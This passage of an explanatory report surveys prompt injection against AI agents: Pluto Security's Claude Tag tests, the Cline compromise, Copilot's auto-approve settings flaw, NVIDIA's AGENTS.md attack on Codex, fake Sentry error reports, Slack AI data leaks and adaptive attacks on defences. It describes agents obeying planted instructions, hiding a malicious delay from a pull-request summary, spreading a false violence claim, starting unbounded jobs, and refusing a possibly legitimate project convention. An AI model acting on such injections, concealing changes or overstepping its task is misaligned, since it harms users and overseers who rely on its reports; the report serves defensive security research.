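The warning was useful, but Doug had no more authority over Mira than the researcher did, and false warnings can spread in the same way. After the two weeks ended, a researcher again posed as Chris and falsely told Ash that a named person was planning violence. Ash emailed the claim to its contacts, and worried recipients were writing to the researcher within minutes.

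### Claude Tag and permissions that follow the channel

Anthropic launched Claude Tag for its Team and Enterprise customers on 23 June 2026, according to its *Release notes* (2026). Pluto Security, which sells security for workplace AI, tested the agent in July in a Slack workspace it controlled. At the time, the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

In channels, Claude Tag acts through its own accounts, no matter who is asking. An administrator attaches credentials and other permissions to the whole organisation, a workspace or a single channel, and everyone in the channel can use them through the agent. If the platform team attached the build server to the channel in the earlier example, Lena could use it as easily as Priya. Lena's request to publish without tests would no longer be a prompt injection, because the operator would have given every member the right to instruct the agent, perhaps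 without meaning to include her.

By default, anyone in the connected Slack workspace can use the agent, even without a Claude account (Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*). The security company Tenable quotes a warning from Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access* that, for a public channel, "the channel's join policy becomes the effective access control". Anthropic recommends keeping powerful credentials in private channels. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* says that the teams who get the most from the agent grant generous access from the start, but it advises administrators to begin with a few channels and extend access one grant at a time.

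When Pluto Security asked the agent from another channel to summarise a private channel that the agent could access, it refused, even when the person asking was a member of both. It answered normally inside the private channel. It also ignored messages that other programs posted through Slack's API.

On Enterprise plans, administrators could keep a bystander's text from the agent by restricting its use to people with certain roles. If an excluded person replies in a thread, the agent is notified that a message has arrived but doesn't receive its text. That would stop Lena's message from influencing the agent. But Anthropic doesn't offer this restriction for a single channel, so it would also prevent her from using the agent everywhere else in the workspace.

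Any channel member can also set the channel's custom instructions unless an administrator blocks this, though members may not realise how much power this gives them. Pluto Security reports that custom instructions go into the system prompt. Someone with no authority over the repository could therefore write text that ranks above its owner's messages.

Anthropic now also lets some organisations use a requester's own permissions in a channel. According to *Personal connectors in channels*, a person can let Claude use tools connected to their own account, such as a calendar. Only that person sees the approval prompt, and Claude can't use the connection for other people's requests or for jobs it starts by itself. While working on the requester's task, Claude is supposed to take direction from that person and treat other people's posts as information. This is very close to what Priya needs, but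 Anthropic describes it as a design goal and gives no test results.

### Refused injections and blocked requests

Pluto Security placed harmless test instructions in Slack messages, GitHub issues and project documentation. Some were plain commands, and others were worded as a teammate's request or a team convention. A person then asked the agent for something neutral, such as a summary. The agent refused the planted instructions from all three sources and identified them as injections. The tool that fetches Slack messages helps by adding a notice before the messages that the model should treat them as data.

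A less obvious attack used the repository's instructions for bug reports and contained no text addressed to an AI. The instructions asked for diagnostic details, including environment variables, which often contain passwords. When the testers asked the agent to run the failing tests and file a bug report, it filed the report but left out the environment and proxy details. It also warned that the template looked like an attempt to extract data.

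The results for CLAUDE.md, which Claude Tag loads automatically as project configuration, are harder to interpret. The agent followed a convention to begin summaries with a certain tag but refused conventions that called for actions, such as posting to a channel. Pluto Security owned the repository, and a real team might reasonably want its agent to post to a channel, so the agent may have rejected a legitimate rule rather than resisted an attack. Because the testers didn't try a genuine convention that required an action, they can't tell how much useful work this caution would prevent.

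The agent was similarly cautious when a channel instruction said that directives in pasted tickets had prior approval, and it refused to carry one out. Whoever sets a channel's instructions may have the authority to give such permission, though giving it would be unwise. *Skill-Inject* also found that explicit permission did not make agents more willing to act.

Pluto Security acknowledges that its payloads were not exhaustive and that the model's behaviour can vary between attempts. It doesn't report how many times it tried each attack, so readers can't calculate even a rough limit like the one based on the Discord agent's 14 refusals.

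Claude Tag's sandbox can contact only addresses that an administrator has allowed, as Anthropic also documents, and this limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The testers asked Claude Tag to contact their own server and then to read a page there, and the network blocked both requests. The audit log recorded which Slack user made the first request and in which thread.

Web search runs outside this barrier. Pluto Security concludes that web search offers no way around the block, but it tested the tool that reads pages, not the search tool. Anthropic states that searches open no new path out of the sandbox.

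Agents can also send data out through connected tools. In one test, the agent created a GitHub issue that did not appear in the exported log of network activity. Anthropic directs administrators to the connected service's own audit log, where such actions appear under the agent's account, so Pluto Security overstates the point when it writes in its summary that they "leave no trace".

### Memory and scheduled jobs

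Claude Tag lets channel members write to the agent's memory, so refusing injections doesn't protect the memory from them. One tester asked the agent in a public channel to remember a harmless invented fact. A different user, who had never joined that channel, asked about the fact in another public channel and received it word for word. A fact saved in a private channel did not appear in a public one. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* confirms that public channels share their memory across the workspace. However, when the agent saved the first fact, it told the tester that the note would be available in future threads "in this channel", which suggests a much smaller audience.

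The agent later repeated the planted fact when answering an open-ended question that didn't mention it. Pluto Security infers that a false claim about how a company operates could spread the same way. The testers planted only a harmless note, but the inference is plausible because they report no check on whether a note was true before the agent saved it.

In one test, the agent refused to save a value that a tester described as an access code, but saved it after the tester described it as non-sensitive.

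Memory can also hold instructions. Anthropic suggests using a message that begins "remember for this channel" to give the agent a standing role in everyone's threads. Lena could use the same wording to record that the team skips its tests on release days. The published tests of the agent don't show whether it would save such a rule, or follow it if Priya later asked for a release. Anthropic explains that notes already saved to the shared workspace memory stay there until an owner deletes them, so making the channel private would not necessarily remove the rule.

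Members can also create scheduled jobs, which Anthropic calls routines. A tester set up a daily job with one sentence and no approval step. These jobs use the channel's credentials, and any member can edit or disable them. According to Pluto Security, a job keeps running if its creator leaves the organisation but stops if someone removes the creator from the channel. The administrators' list of scheduled work shows each job's schedule and prompt but not its creator.

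Anthropic notes that a scheduled job can't reach anything the channel can't already reach. But a person who makes an interactive request is waiting for the answer and may notice a mistake. A scheduled job that made sense in July could still be changing a repository in December, after everyone has forgotten it.

A stranger had more difficulty redirecting the agent than a member did. When the testers hid a request for a daily job in a ticket and asked the agent to summarize the ticket, it refused to create the job and invited them to ask for it directly.

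The Discord agents also turned casual requests into open-ended jobs. When asked to keep checking a file, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition. In another test, a non-owner told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens, and Flux created a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. Nobody had to approve these jobs or set an end date for them.

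### Comparing the two sets of results

Claude Tag resisted injections much better than the Discord agents did, but the two groups tested different systems in different ways.

| | Shapira and colleagues | Pluto Security |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Kimi K2.5 (four agents), Claude Opus 4.6 (two) | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Who may instruct the agent | One owner, though others can write to it | By default, anyone in the channel |
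| Permissions | Unrestricted command line and editable standing instructions | Whatever an administrator attaches to the channel |
| Outgoing traffic | No limit described | Only to permitted addresses |
| Testers | Twenty researchers, free to invent and revise attacks for two weeks | One security company, using harmless test instructions |

Some of the apparent difference comes from who counts as authorised. When Mira moved a file at a non-owner's request, the researchers recorded a failure. If Claude Tag did the same for a channel member, that would be ordinary use.

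The attacks also differed. The researcher who exploited Ash's guilt pressured the agent for over an hour, while most of the injections against Claude Tag were in material it read while handling a person's neutral request. Pluto Security reports no comparable attempt to exploit guilt and no attempt to impersonate an administrator, so it isn't known how Claude Tag would have responded to either.

Among the Discord agents, the worst failures mostly involved Ash and Jarvis, which used Kimi, while the Claude agents resisted the fake Andy. This might reflect a difference between the models, but the researchers did not run the same attacks on both, and Ash received far more attention than the others. The Claude agents also ran commands for people who had no right to ask. Doug and Mira responded differently to the same request despite having the same model and owner, so comparing the models properly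 would require repeating each attack many times.

A single test can show how the program around a model works. Notes passed between users because Anthropic built public-channel memory to be shared, so this should happen with any model. The refusals, however, depend on the model. Anthropic has released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 since the tests and has not said in its release notes which model Claude Tag now uses.

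## Case reports: disclosed flaws and incidents

Pluto Security's test was a demonstration, meaning that researchers made an attack work under conditions they controlled. It attacked an agent in its own workspace, so its findings show how Claude Tag behaves, not what anyone has done to a customer. A confirmed flaw is stronger evidence because the vendor has acknowledged and patched it, though attackers may never have used it. An incident is an attack that affected people who had not agreed to take part. First-hand accounts of incidents are much harder to find than demonstrations, and the best one for coding tools concerns Cline.

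### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as an editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up a second agent to sort incoming bug reports. Whenever someone opened an issue in Cline's GitHub repository, GitHub started a temporary machine on which Claude read the issue and responded. Any GitHub user could trigger this, and Claude had access to a command line. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), explains that an attacker could write an issue title that tricked Claude into running the attacker's code.

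The machine could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't change Cline's code. However, it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. An attacker's code could leave altered files in the cache, and when the nightly job loaded them, the attacker could steal the credentials for publishing Cline. Those credentials also worked for ordinary releases, so anyone who could file a bug report might have been able to get malicious code onto the computers of everyone who updated Cline.

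Adnan Khan, a security researcher, discovered the flaw in late December and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. He tested it on a copy of the repository. In *Clinejection*, written under the name adnanthekhan, he says Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command in every attempt, but he doesn't say how many attempts he made. The command installed a software package that ran its own script during installation, so Claude couldn't inspect the script first. Khan contacted Cline repeatedly over the next five weeks, then published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the bug-sorting agent within 30 minutes.

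Cline also tried to cancel its publishing credentials that day, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program. The maintainers had checked a management page that didn't list the exposed token. On 10 February, Khan passed on an anonymous email whose sender claimed to have working credentials, and Cline replied the next day that it had replaced them all. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of the program, which stayed available for about eight hours.

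The only functional change was that installing Cline also installed OpenClaw, the program that ran the Discord agents. Rizwan points out that OpenClaw is legitimate software, and he says nobody accessed user data and the impact was low. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Users therefore received software they hadn't asked for, and an attacker could have used the same token to deliver far more harmful software.

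It is less certain that prompt injection caused the incident. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used the bug-sorting agent to steal the token, but he doesn't document the theft. Khan found failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February that suggested someone had tampered with the cache. He called the bug-sorting agent the most obvious way in but said it was unclear whether the attacker had used it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, another reconstruction, says the attacker used the agent after finding Khan's test before he published it. Injection is the most likely explanation, since the failures occurred while the agent was still running and none of these accounts proposes another route.

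The incident also depended on an ordinary mistake by Cline, which had deleted the wrong token. By 17 February, the vulnerable agent had been gone for eight days, and the attack would have failed without that mistake.

Cline's fix limits what an injection can do instead of relying on a model that resists injection better. Rizwan says that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no command line. Jobs that handle publishing credentials no longer use the cache, and Cline has replaced its long-lived npm tokens with credentials tied to a particular release job. Rizwan describes the old arrangement as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", which is a useful description because it assumes that some injection will eventually work.

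At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex running in the vendors' own GitHub repositories. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that an injection in a GitHub issue let the researchers run code through Claude Code and steal credentials for GitHub and Anthropic's API. Anthropic released several patches and assigned the flaw the public vulnerability identifier CVE-2026-54316. The vendors shipped similar default settings to customers, so customers could have had the same weakness.

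### Copilot's configuration flaw

Developers using GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code normally had to approve each command. Johann Rehberger found a way around this and described it in *GitHub Copilot*, on Embrace The Red. Copilot could create and edit project files without approval, and it saved the changes immediately. One of those files held the project's editor settings, including an experimental option to approve every action automatically. An injection in a source file, web page or issue could get Copilot to turn on that option and then run any command the attacker chose.

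Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft confirmed it, later said it was already tracking the issue, and released a fix in August. Two other researchers also appear to have found it independently. In the flaw's catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the possible technical impact as "total" on 13 August. It listed exploitation as "none", though CISA can record only the attacks it knows about.

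Rehberger also made a version with instructions invisible to a developer reading the file. It worked several times, but he found such attacks unreliable and says models often refuse them.

The patch didn't fix the wider design problem. Rehberger noted that Copilot could also write to other sensitive files, such as files that define automated tasks or add MCP servers. If a developer used two agents in the same project, one could loosen the other's restrictions. He would prefer a person to approve each file change before the editor saves it. AIShellJack's attack on source files shows why approving commands alone isn't enough.

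### NVIDIA's AGENTS.md finding in Codex

OpenAI responded differently to a report about Codex from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to test them. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the team asked Codex to change the greeting printed by a small program that depended on a malicious library they had written. When the library ran during the build, it detected that it was inside Codex and wrote an AGENTS.md file with new instructions.

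Instructions in a project instruction file directed Codex to ignore the user's request, add a five-minute delay to the program and conceal it. Codex added the delay, along with a comment instructing any AI that summarised the change not to mention it. The summary of the resulting pull request left the delay out. The attack exploited Codex's trust in project instruction files, and the comment served as a second injection that hid the delay from anyone who read only the summary.

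NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked how much risk it added beyond that of an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether a reviewer would see the delay among the changed lines. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack didn't significantly increase the risk and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", since the attacker must already be able to run code, but argues that agents add a new kind of danger.

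OpenAI's argument is especially strong for this example. The program calls the malicious library whenever it runs, so the library could have caused the delay without Codex. Using Codex lets the attacker change the team's own code under a misleading summary, and that change would remain even if the team later removed the library. The change could also matter more if the attacker chose something subtler than a five-minute delay.

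The case remains a demonstration, and OpenAI has not issued a fix. NVIDIA recommends that teams pin the exact versions of their dependencies, restrict who can write to AGENTS.md and watch for unexpected changes to it. It also suggests using other agents to review pull requests. Those agents would need protection too, because in NVIDIA's test a single comment misled the agent that wrote the summary.

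### False error reports through Sentry

In June 2026, Tenet Security published an attack on coding agents that requires no access to a project's code. It uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites send Sentry reports from their visitors' browsers, so their pages contain a public key that lets anyone submit reports but not read them. An attacker can use this key to submit a false error report that includes a supposed fix. When a developer asks a coding agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetches the report through MCP and may run the attacker's commands with the developer's full permissions.

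A false Sentry report resembles the stranger's issue in the date library, but it is harder to spot because it appears to come from the team's own application, whereas an issue shows which account wrote it. The attacker can also format the text to look like Sentry's own advice.

Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports Tenet's claim of an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. He doesn't say whether that is a share of attempts, agents or organisations. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with keys that would accept a false report. The attack works only if an organisation has connected a coding agent to Sentry, and the figure doesn't show how many of them had. Both figures come from Tenet, which sells security for AI agents.

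The accounts also differ on where Tenet tested the attack. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) says that more than 100 agents acted on injected errors "in controlled testing", but also that agents ran Tenet's code at organisations as large as a Fortune 500 company. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says that assistants at more than 100 companies ran the test code. If they did, the test was close to an incident.

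Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. According to Tenet, as reported by the news site Forkast, Sentry acknowledged the findings that day but declined to fix the root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a filter for one string, which an attacker could presumably avoid by changing the wording.

Sentry accepts reports from any visitor's browser, so it can't easily tell a real crash from an invented one. It could mark the parts of a report that outsiders control, but that alone might not help much. Tenet found that agents ran the commands even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data, and the experiments on role confusion suggest that models often give a correct label too little weight. Other monitoring and ticketing services also pass outsiders' text to agents, so a fix at Sentry would address only one source.

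### Chat assistants in 2024

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp tried to trace a parcel through the delivery company DPD's chatbot. When it couldn't help, he got it to swear and to write a poem about how useless it was, then published the conversation. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot. This was a direct injection because Beauchamp, as a customer, had no authority to remove the company's limits on how its chatbot speaks. Although the service was live, he misused only the chatbot's ability to speak for DPD, and the only harm was to the company's reputation.

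An assistant that can read private messages can do more damage. Slack AI answered users' questions about messages in their workspace by searching their private channels and all public channels, including those they had never joined. In August 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* showed how someone with an account in the workspace could use this to obtain a message they weren't allowed to read.

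PromptArmor, which sells security monitoring for AI products, gave an example of an attack on Slack AI. A user had saved an API key, a kind of password for software, in a private channel. The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. When the user asked Slack AI for the key, it read both messages and answered with a link presented as a request to log in again. The link led to the attacker's site and had the key in its address, so clicking it would send the key to the attacker. The attacker never gained access to the private channel but exploited the user's access to it.

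Slack AI's answer cited the private message but not the attacker's. In a related test, where the link led to a fake login page, it did cite the attacker's message, so the citations were not a reliable warning.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August. Five days later, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It said that all members of a workspace can search messages in public channels and that "This is intended behavior." The search was working as intended, but PromptArmor was objecting to what Slack AI did with the results. In *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, Willison (2024) wrote that the reply showed Slack didn't yet understand the problem.

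PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the same day. Slack (2024) said that the attack required "very limited and specific circumstances" and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. This case is therefore a confirmed flaw. PromptArmor also warned that an attacker without an account might succeed by hiding instructions in a document that somebody uploaded, because Slack AI had begun searching files on 14 August. PromptArmor had finished testing before then and did not try this attack.

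### How link previews leak data

The Slack AI attack worked only if the victim clicked the link, but link previews can remove that requirement. When someone posts a web address, apps such as Slack and Discord fetch the page to display its title and a picture. The address can include extra text after the site's name, which the site's owner can read in the server's records. If an injection gets an assistant to post a link to the attacker's site with private data in the address, the app sends that data to the attacker when it fetches the preview.

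In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, published on Embrace The Red, Rehberger used Slack to explain how link previews can leak data. Willison (2024) wrote about the article in a post of the same title and said he hadn't thought of this kind of leak before. Slack previews links in messages from apps by default, but a developer can turn previews off when the app posts a message.

Limiting which addresses an assistant's own environment can contact wouldn't stop this attack, because the messaging app makes the request. The assistant only has to post a message, as it normally does. In Priya's channel, the stranger could ask the assistant to put the build server's configuration in a link instead of a public comment, and Slack would deliver it as soon as the assistant replied.

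The same weakness has appeared in other products. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw was exposed by default when used through Telegram, and it recommended a setting that disables previews. Turning off previews stops the automatic leak but doesn't prevent a person from clicking the link. *CVE-2025-34072*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records the same flaw in an MCP server for Slack that Anthropic has since deprecated.

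### Who is responsible

Vendors sometimes answer these reports by saying that the product worked as designed or that the attacker could have done the same damage anyway. Researchers reply that the assistant adds a new step. Comparing what the attacker can do with and without the assistant helps in judging these claims.

| Case | What the attacker could already do | What the assistant made possible |
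|---|---|---|
| Cline | Open an issue for the maintainers to read | Running code on a machine that shared files with the release job |
| Copilot | Put text where a developer's assistant would read it | Running commands on the developer's computer |
| Codex | Run code through a malicious library | A disguised change to the team's own code |
| Sentry | Submit a false error report | Running commands on the developer's computer |
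| Slack AI | Post in a public channel | Putting somebody's private text into a link to the attacker's site |

By this test, OpenAI has a good argument and Slack's first reply was weak. Posting in a public channel gave nobody access to private messages until Slack AI combined public and private content. The attacker in the OpenAI case could already run code, so Codex added much less to what they could do. The Sentry attack is closer to the Slack case, although a hurried developer might have followed the false advice even without an agent.

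The test doesn't determine who should provide the fix. Microsoft could fix Copilot's flaw because it controlled both the assistant and the settings file. In the Sentry case, Sentry accepts the false report, another company makes the agent that follows it, and the developer's team connects the two. Sentry can filter reports, but the agent's maker and the team have more control over whether text from an error report can lead to a command. Each can plausibly say the others should have acted.

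GitHub has also given users part of the responsibility. The Stack reports that GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant model in his tests of Copilot Chat, but could still reliably trick it. He wrote that, for now, people need to monitor the model's actions carefully. That advice is sensible, but people can only monitor what they can see. In NVIDIA's demonstration, the summary hid the change, and Slack AI's answer left out the attacker's message.

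### Why disclosures don't give a rate of attack

Disclosures don't show how often attacks happen, because they provide neither the number of attacks nor the number of occasions on which one could have happened. Researchers choose which products to test and seldom publish failed attempts. Popular products will attract more testing than obscure ones, and several researchers can report the same flaw, as three apparently did with Copilot. An increase in disclosures may therefore reflect more research, more vulnerable products or more attacks.

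Attacks can also go unnoticed. SC Media explains that the Sentry attack is hard for security tools to detect because it looks like authorised user activity. Slack said it had no evidence of unauthorised access, which is reassuring only to the extent that its records would have shown such access. Khan noticed the suspicious failures at Cline because he already knew about the flaw and was regularly checking the public logs for signs of its use.

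Tenet identified 2,388 organisations that could have received a false error report, but that doesn't mean anyone sent them one. PromptArmor's public test let people check whether their assistants leaked data through link previews. Because participants chose to take part, the results can't show what share of all assistants have the flaw.

Nakibly and Babo's search of GitHub comes closer to measuring real attacks. They found one hidden attack in README files for every 500,000 repositories, which suggests that such attacks were rare in popular projects. But the search couldn't count text that somebody had already removed, or anything in private Slack channels. Even an accurate rate per repository would be a poor guide to the risk for a project like Cline, where one issue could have given an attacker access to the publishing credentials.

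## Adversarial tests of prompts, filters and model training

After its compromise, Cline removed command-line access from its automation. Many developers start with a less drastic step and try to make the assistant less likely to obey an injection. They can mark outside text in the prompt, screen it with a separate program, or train the model to ignore instructions in it. Researchers who test these defences know how many attacks they tried, so they can report how often attacks succeed, which can't be worked out from disclosures. The success rate depends heavily on whether the attacks are static (fixed in advance) or adaptive.

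### How the defences work

Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers and tells the model which to follow. In Priya's thread, the relay program would put the stranger's issue between two markers, and the system text would state that nothing between them is an instruction. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside a product called Prompt Shields. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the model would read Priya's request for a fix, then the issue, then her request again. Both methods are easy to add because they change only the prompt.

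A filter is a separate classifier, usually a small language model trained on harmless texts and known injections. It scores the issue, and if the score is too high, the program withholds the text or refuses the request. In a software project, a strict threshold would also block some ordinary bug reports, since they are full of commands.

Some detectors instead test what the text does to a model. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the outside text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by one to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from something in the results rather than the user.

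Models can also be trained to resist injections. StruQ trains a model on prompts with separate fields for instructions and data. Some of the data contains injections, and the model learns to answer as if they were absent. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of replies to the same poisoned prompt, so that it prefers the reply that ignores the injection. If the prompt contained the stranger's issue, the preferred reply would deal with the build failure and the other would post the server's configuration. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning to train models on the instruction hierarchy. In one kind of exercise, the model receives a system message with an instruction never to reveal a PIN and a lower-ranked message designed to extract it. A program rewards the model for keeping the PIN secret.

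### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested attacks on twelve published defences, ten of which apply to prompt injection. The developers of most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero for the attacks they tried.

In each of the team's automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes several texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the scores to propose better ones. In one version, a language model rewrites the most promising texts. In another, reinforcement learning trains the model that proposes the texts. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked defended systems by hand.

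AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools and the injection arrives in a tool's output. Its own static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but an automated search for attacks raised the rate above 95% against both defences.

One attack in a simulated Slack workspace beat sandwiching by telling the agent that, as a check, it had to invite an outsider before it could write to a channel for the user. Repeating the user's request does not help here, because the agent is still working on that request and treats the invitation as a step towards it.

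| Defence | Kind | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| MELON | Comparison of two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The rows aren't a ranking, because the team often used different benchmarks for different defences. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. Many of the texts that succeeded against StruQ imitated a system prompt, as role confusion would predict. The texts that passed the filters often looked like routine office policy, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also stop a lot of harmless text. The search found texts that beat MELON by telling the agent to ignore the injected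 request if its task was to write a summary.

These attackers had advantages the stranger may lack. Nasr and colleagues gave the search each filter's confidence score after every attempt and assumed the attacker knew the defence and had plenty of computing power. Security researchers usually assume attackers know the defence, since one that depends on secrecy fails once somebody works out the design. People in the competition had less feedback but still got 123 injections past the filters in the strictest setting. On a subset of scenarios where the team compared the two, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

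The rate rose from 1% to over 95% partly because an adaptive search can keep trying until something works, while a static test uses a prepared text. The higher figure is therefore not the chance that the stranger's first issue would succeed. But the stranger could test attempts on a private copy of the same assistant, as Khan did with Cline's repository, and post only the text that worked.

Static tests can even favour the weaker of two defences. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared two ways of teaching a model to respond to a poisoned prompt as it would to a clean one. The output method trains the model to reproduce its entire reply to the clean prompt, including its reasoning. The activation method trains hidden states instead, by minimising

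L = Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖ h(poisoned)[ℓ, t] − h₀(clean)[ℓ, t] ‖²

Here h is the hidden state of the model in training, h₀ is that of the original model, ℓ runs over the layers, and t runs over the tokens, typically about six, that the two prompts share just before the reply. The aim is for the model to begin its reply in the state it would have been in without the injection.

On one static benchmark, attacks on gpt-oss-20b succeeded 4.4% of the time after output training and 29.6% after activation training. When Shah and colleagues trained an attacker against each defended model, attacks succeeded more often after output training (57.4%) than after activation training (37.0%). With a small Gemma model, both methods reduced the success of static attacks to nearly zero, but neither was effective against the trained attacker. All of these tests were single exchanges without tools, unlike typical use of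 a coding agent.

### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, they controlled one piece of outside material, such as a code comment or a pull request description. They could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to make the model take.

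To succeed, a participant usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action without revealing it in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

Attacks on coding agents succeeded in 2.51% of attempts, compared with 3.13% for agents that operate a graphical interface and 4.82% for agents that use other tools. The organisers suggest the coding scenarios, which they built from real coding sessions, looked more like the data in the models' safety training. Across all settings, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

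Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because a real attacker would know less about the conversation. That is true, but two features of their count lower the rates. The denominator includes every experimental attempt by every beginner, and the concealment rule excludes attacks in which the agent did the harm and then mentioned it. Those attacks still matter, because if the assistant posts the build server's configuration in a public comment, Priya gains little from reading about it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also met the conditions on the reply, which gives the published 8.5%. The same calculation for Opus 4.5 implies that it carried out the action in about 2% of attempts, four times its published rate.

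The organisers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A strong model can therefore resist attacks written for weaker models and still fail against attacks written for it.

### Rates in system cards

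A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards for its Opus models give separate prompt injection rates for coding, browsing and other uses.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models on 9 November, so the rates below are for their predecessors.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
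|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, no added safeguards | Per attempt | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | Per attempt | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
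| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's report on the model's card, and the Opus 4.8 browser results also come from VentureBeat. The Gray Swan results come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

The coding result is the best in the table, but its strength depends on how many attempts were made. If the whole test was 200 attempts, seeing no successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%. If Anthropic allowed 200 attempts in each of many scenarios, the result is much stronger. Either way, it covers only one constrained coding environment. In other coding tests, the slightly older Opus 4.5 obeyed some harmful skills and ran Khan's planted command.

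For later models, Anthropic mostly reports comparisons. In the Claude Mythos 5 card, Anthropic places the model between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests, and reports the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5.

Attacks on Opus 5 also had a 0% success rate across 129 browser scenarios, the basis for The Decoder's headline. Opus 4.8 had already reached zero across 129 browser environments with its reasoning mode turned off, so the advance may be smaller than the headline suggests. The gap between 31.5% and 0.5% for Opus 4.8 shows how much of a product's resistance can come from safeguards around the model, and a team that connects the same model to its own relay program may not get all of them.

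OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered much less. According to VentureBeat, it reported tests of only known attacks, and only on connectors, which link the model to outside services such as email.

### OpenAI's GPT-Red

OpenAI has since published more about how it trains models against injection. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built only to attack other models. It learns by self-play, in which the attacker and defenders train against each other.

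Each round begins with an ordinary task, such as a coding job, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to upload a password. The attacker may edit one tool result or a few unimportant files. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The attacker is rewarded if the final version achieves the goal within the rules. The defender is rewarded for resisting and completing the original task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find others. OpenAI used several defenders because an attacker that faced only one tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks.

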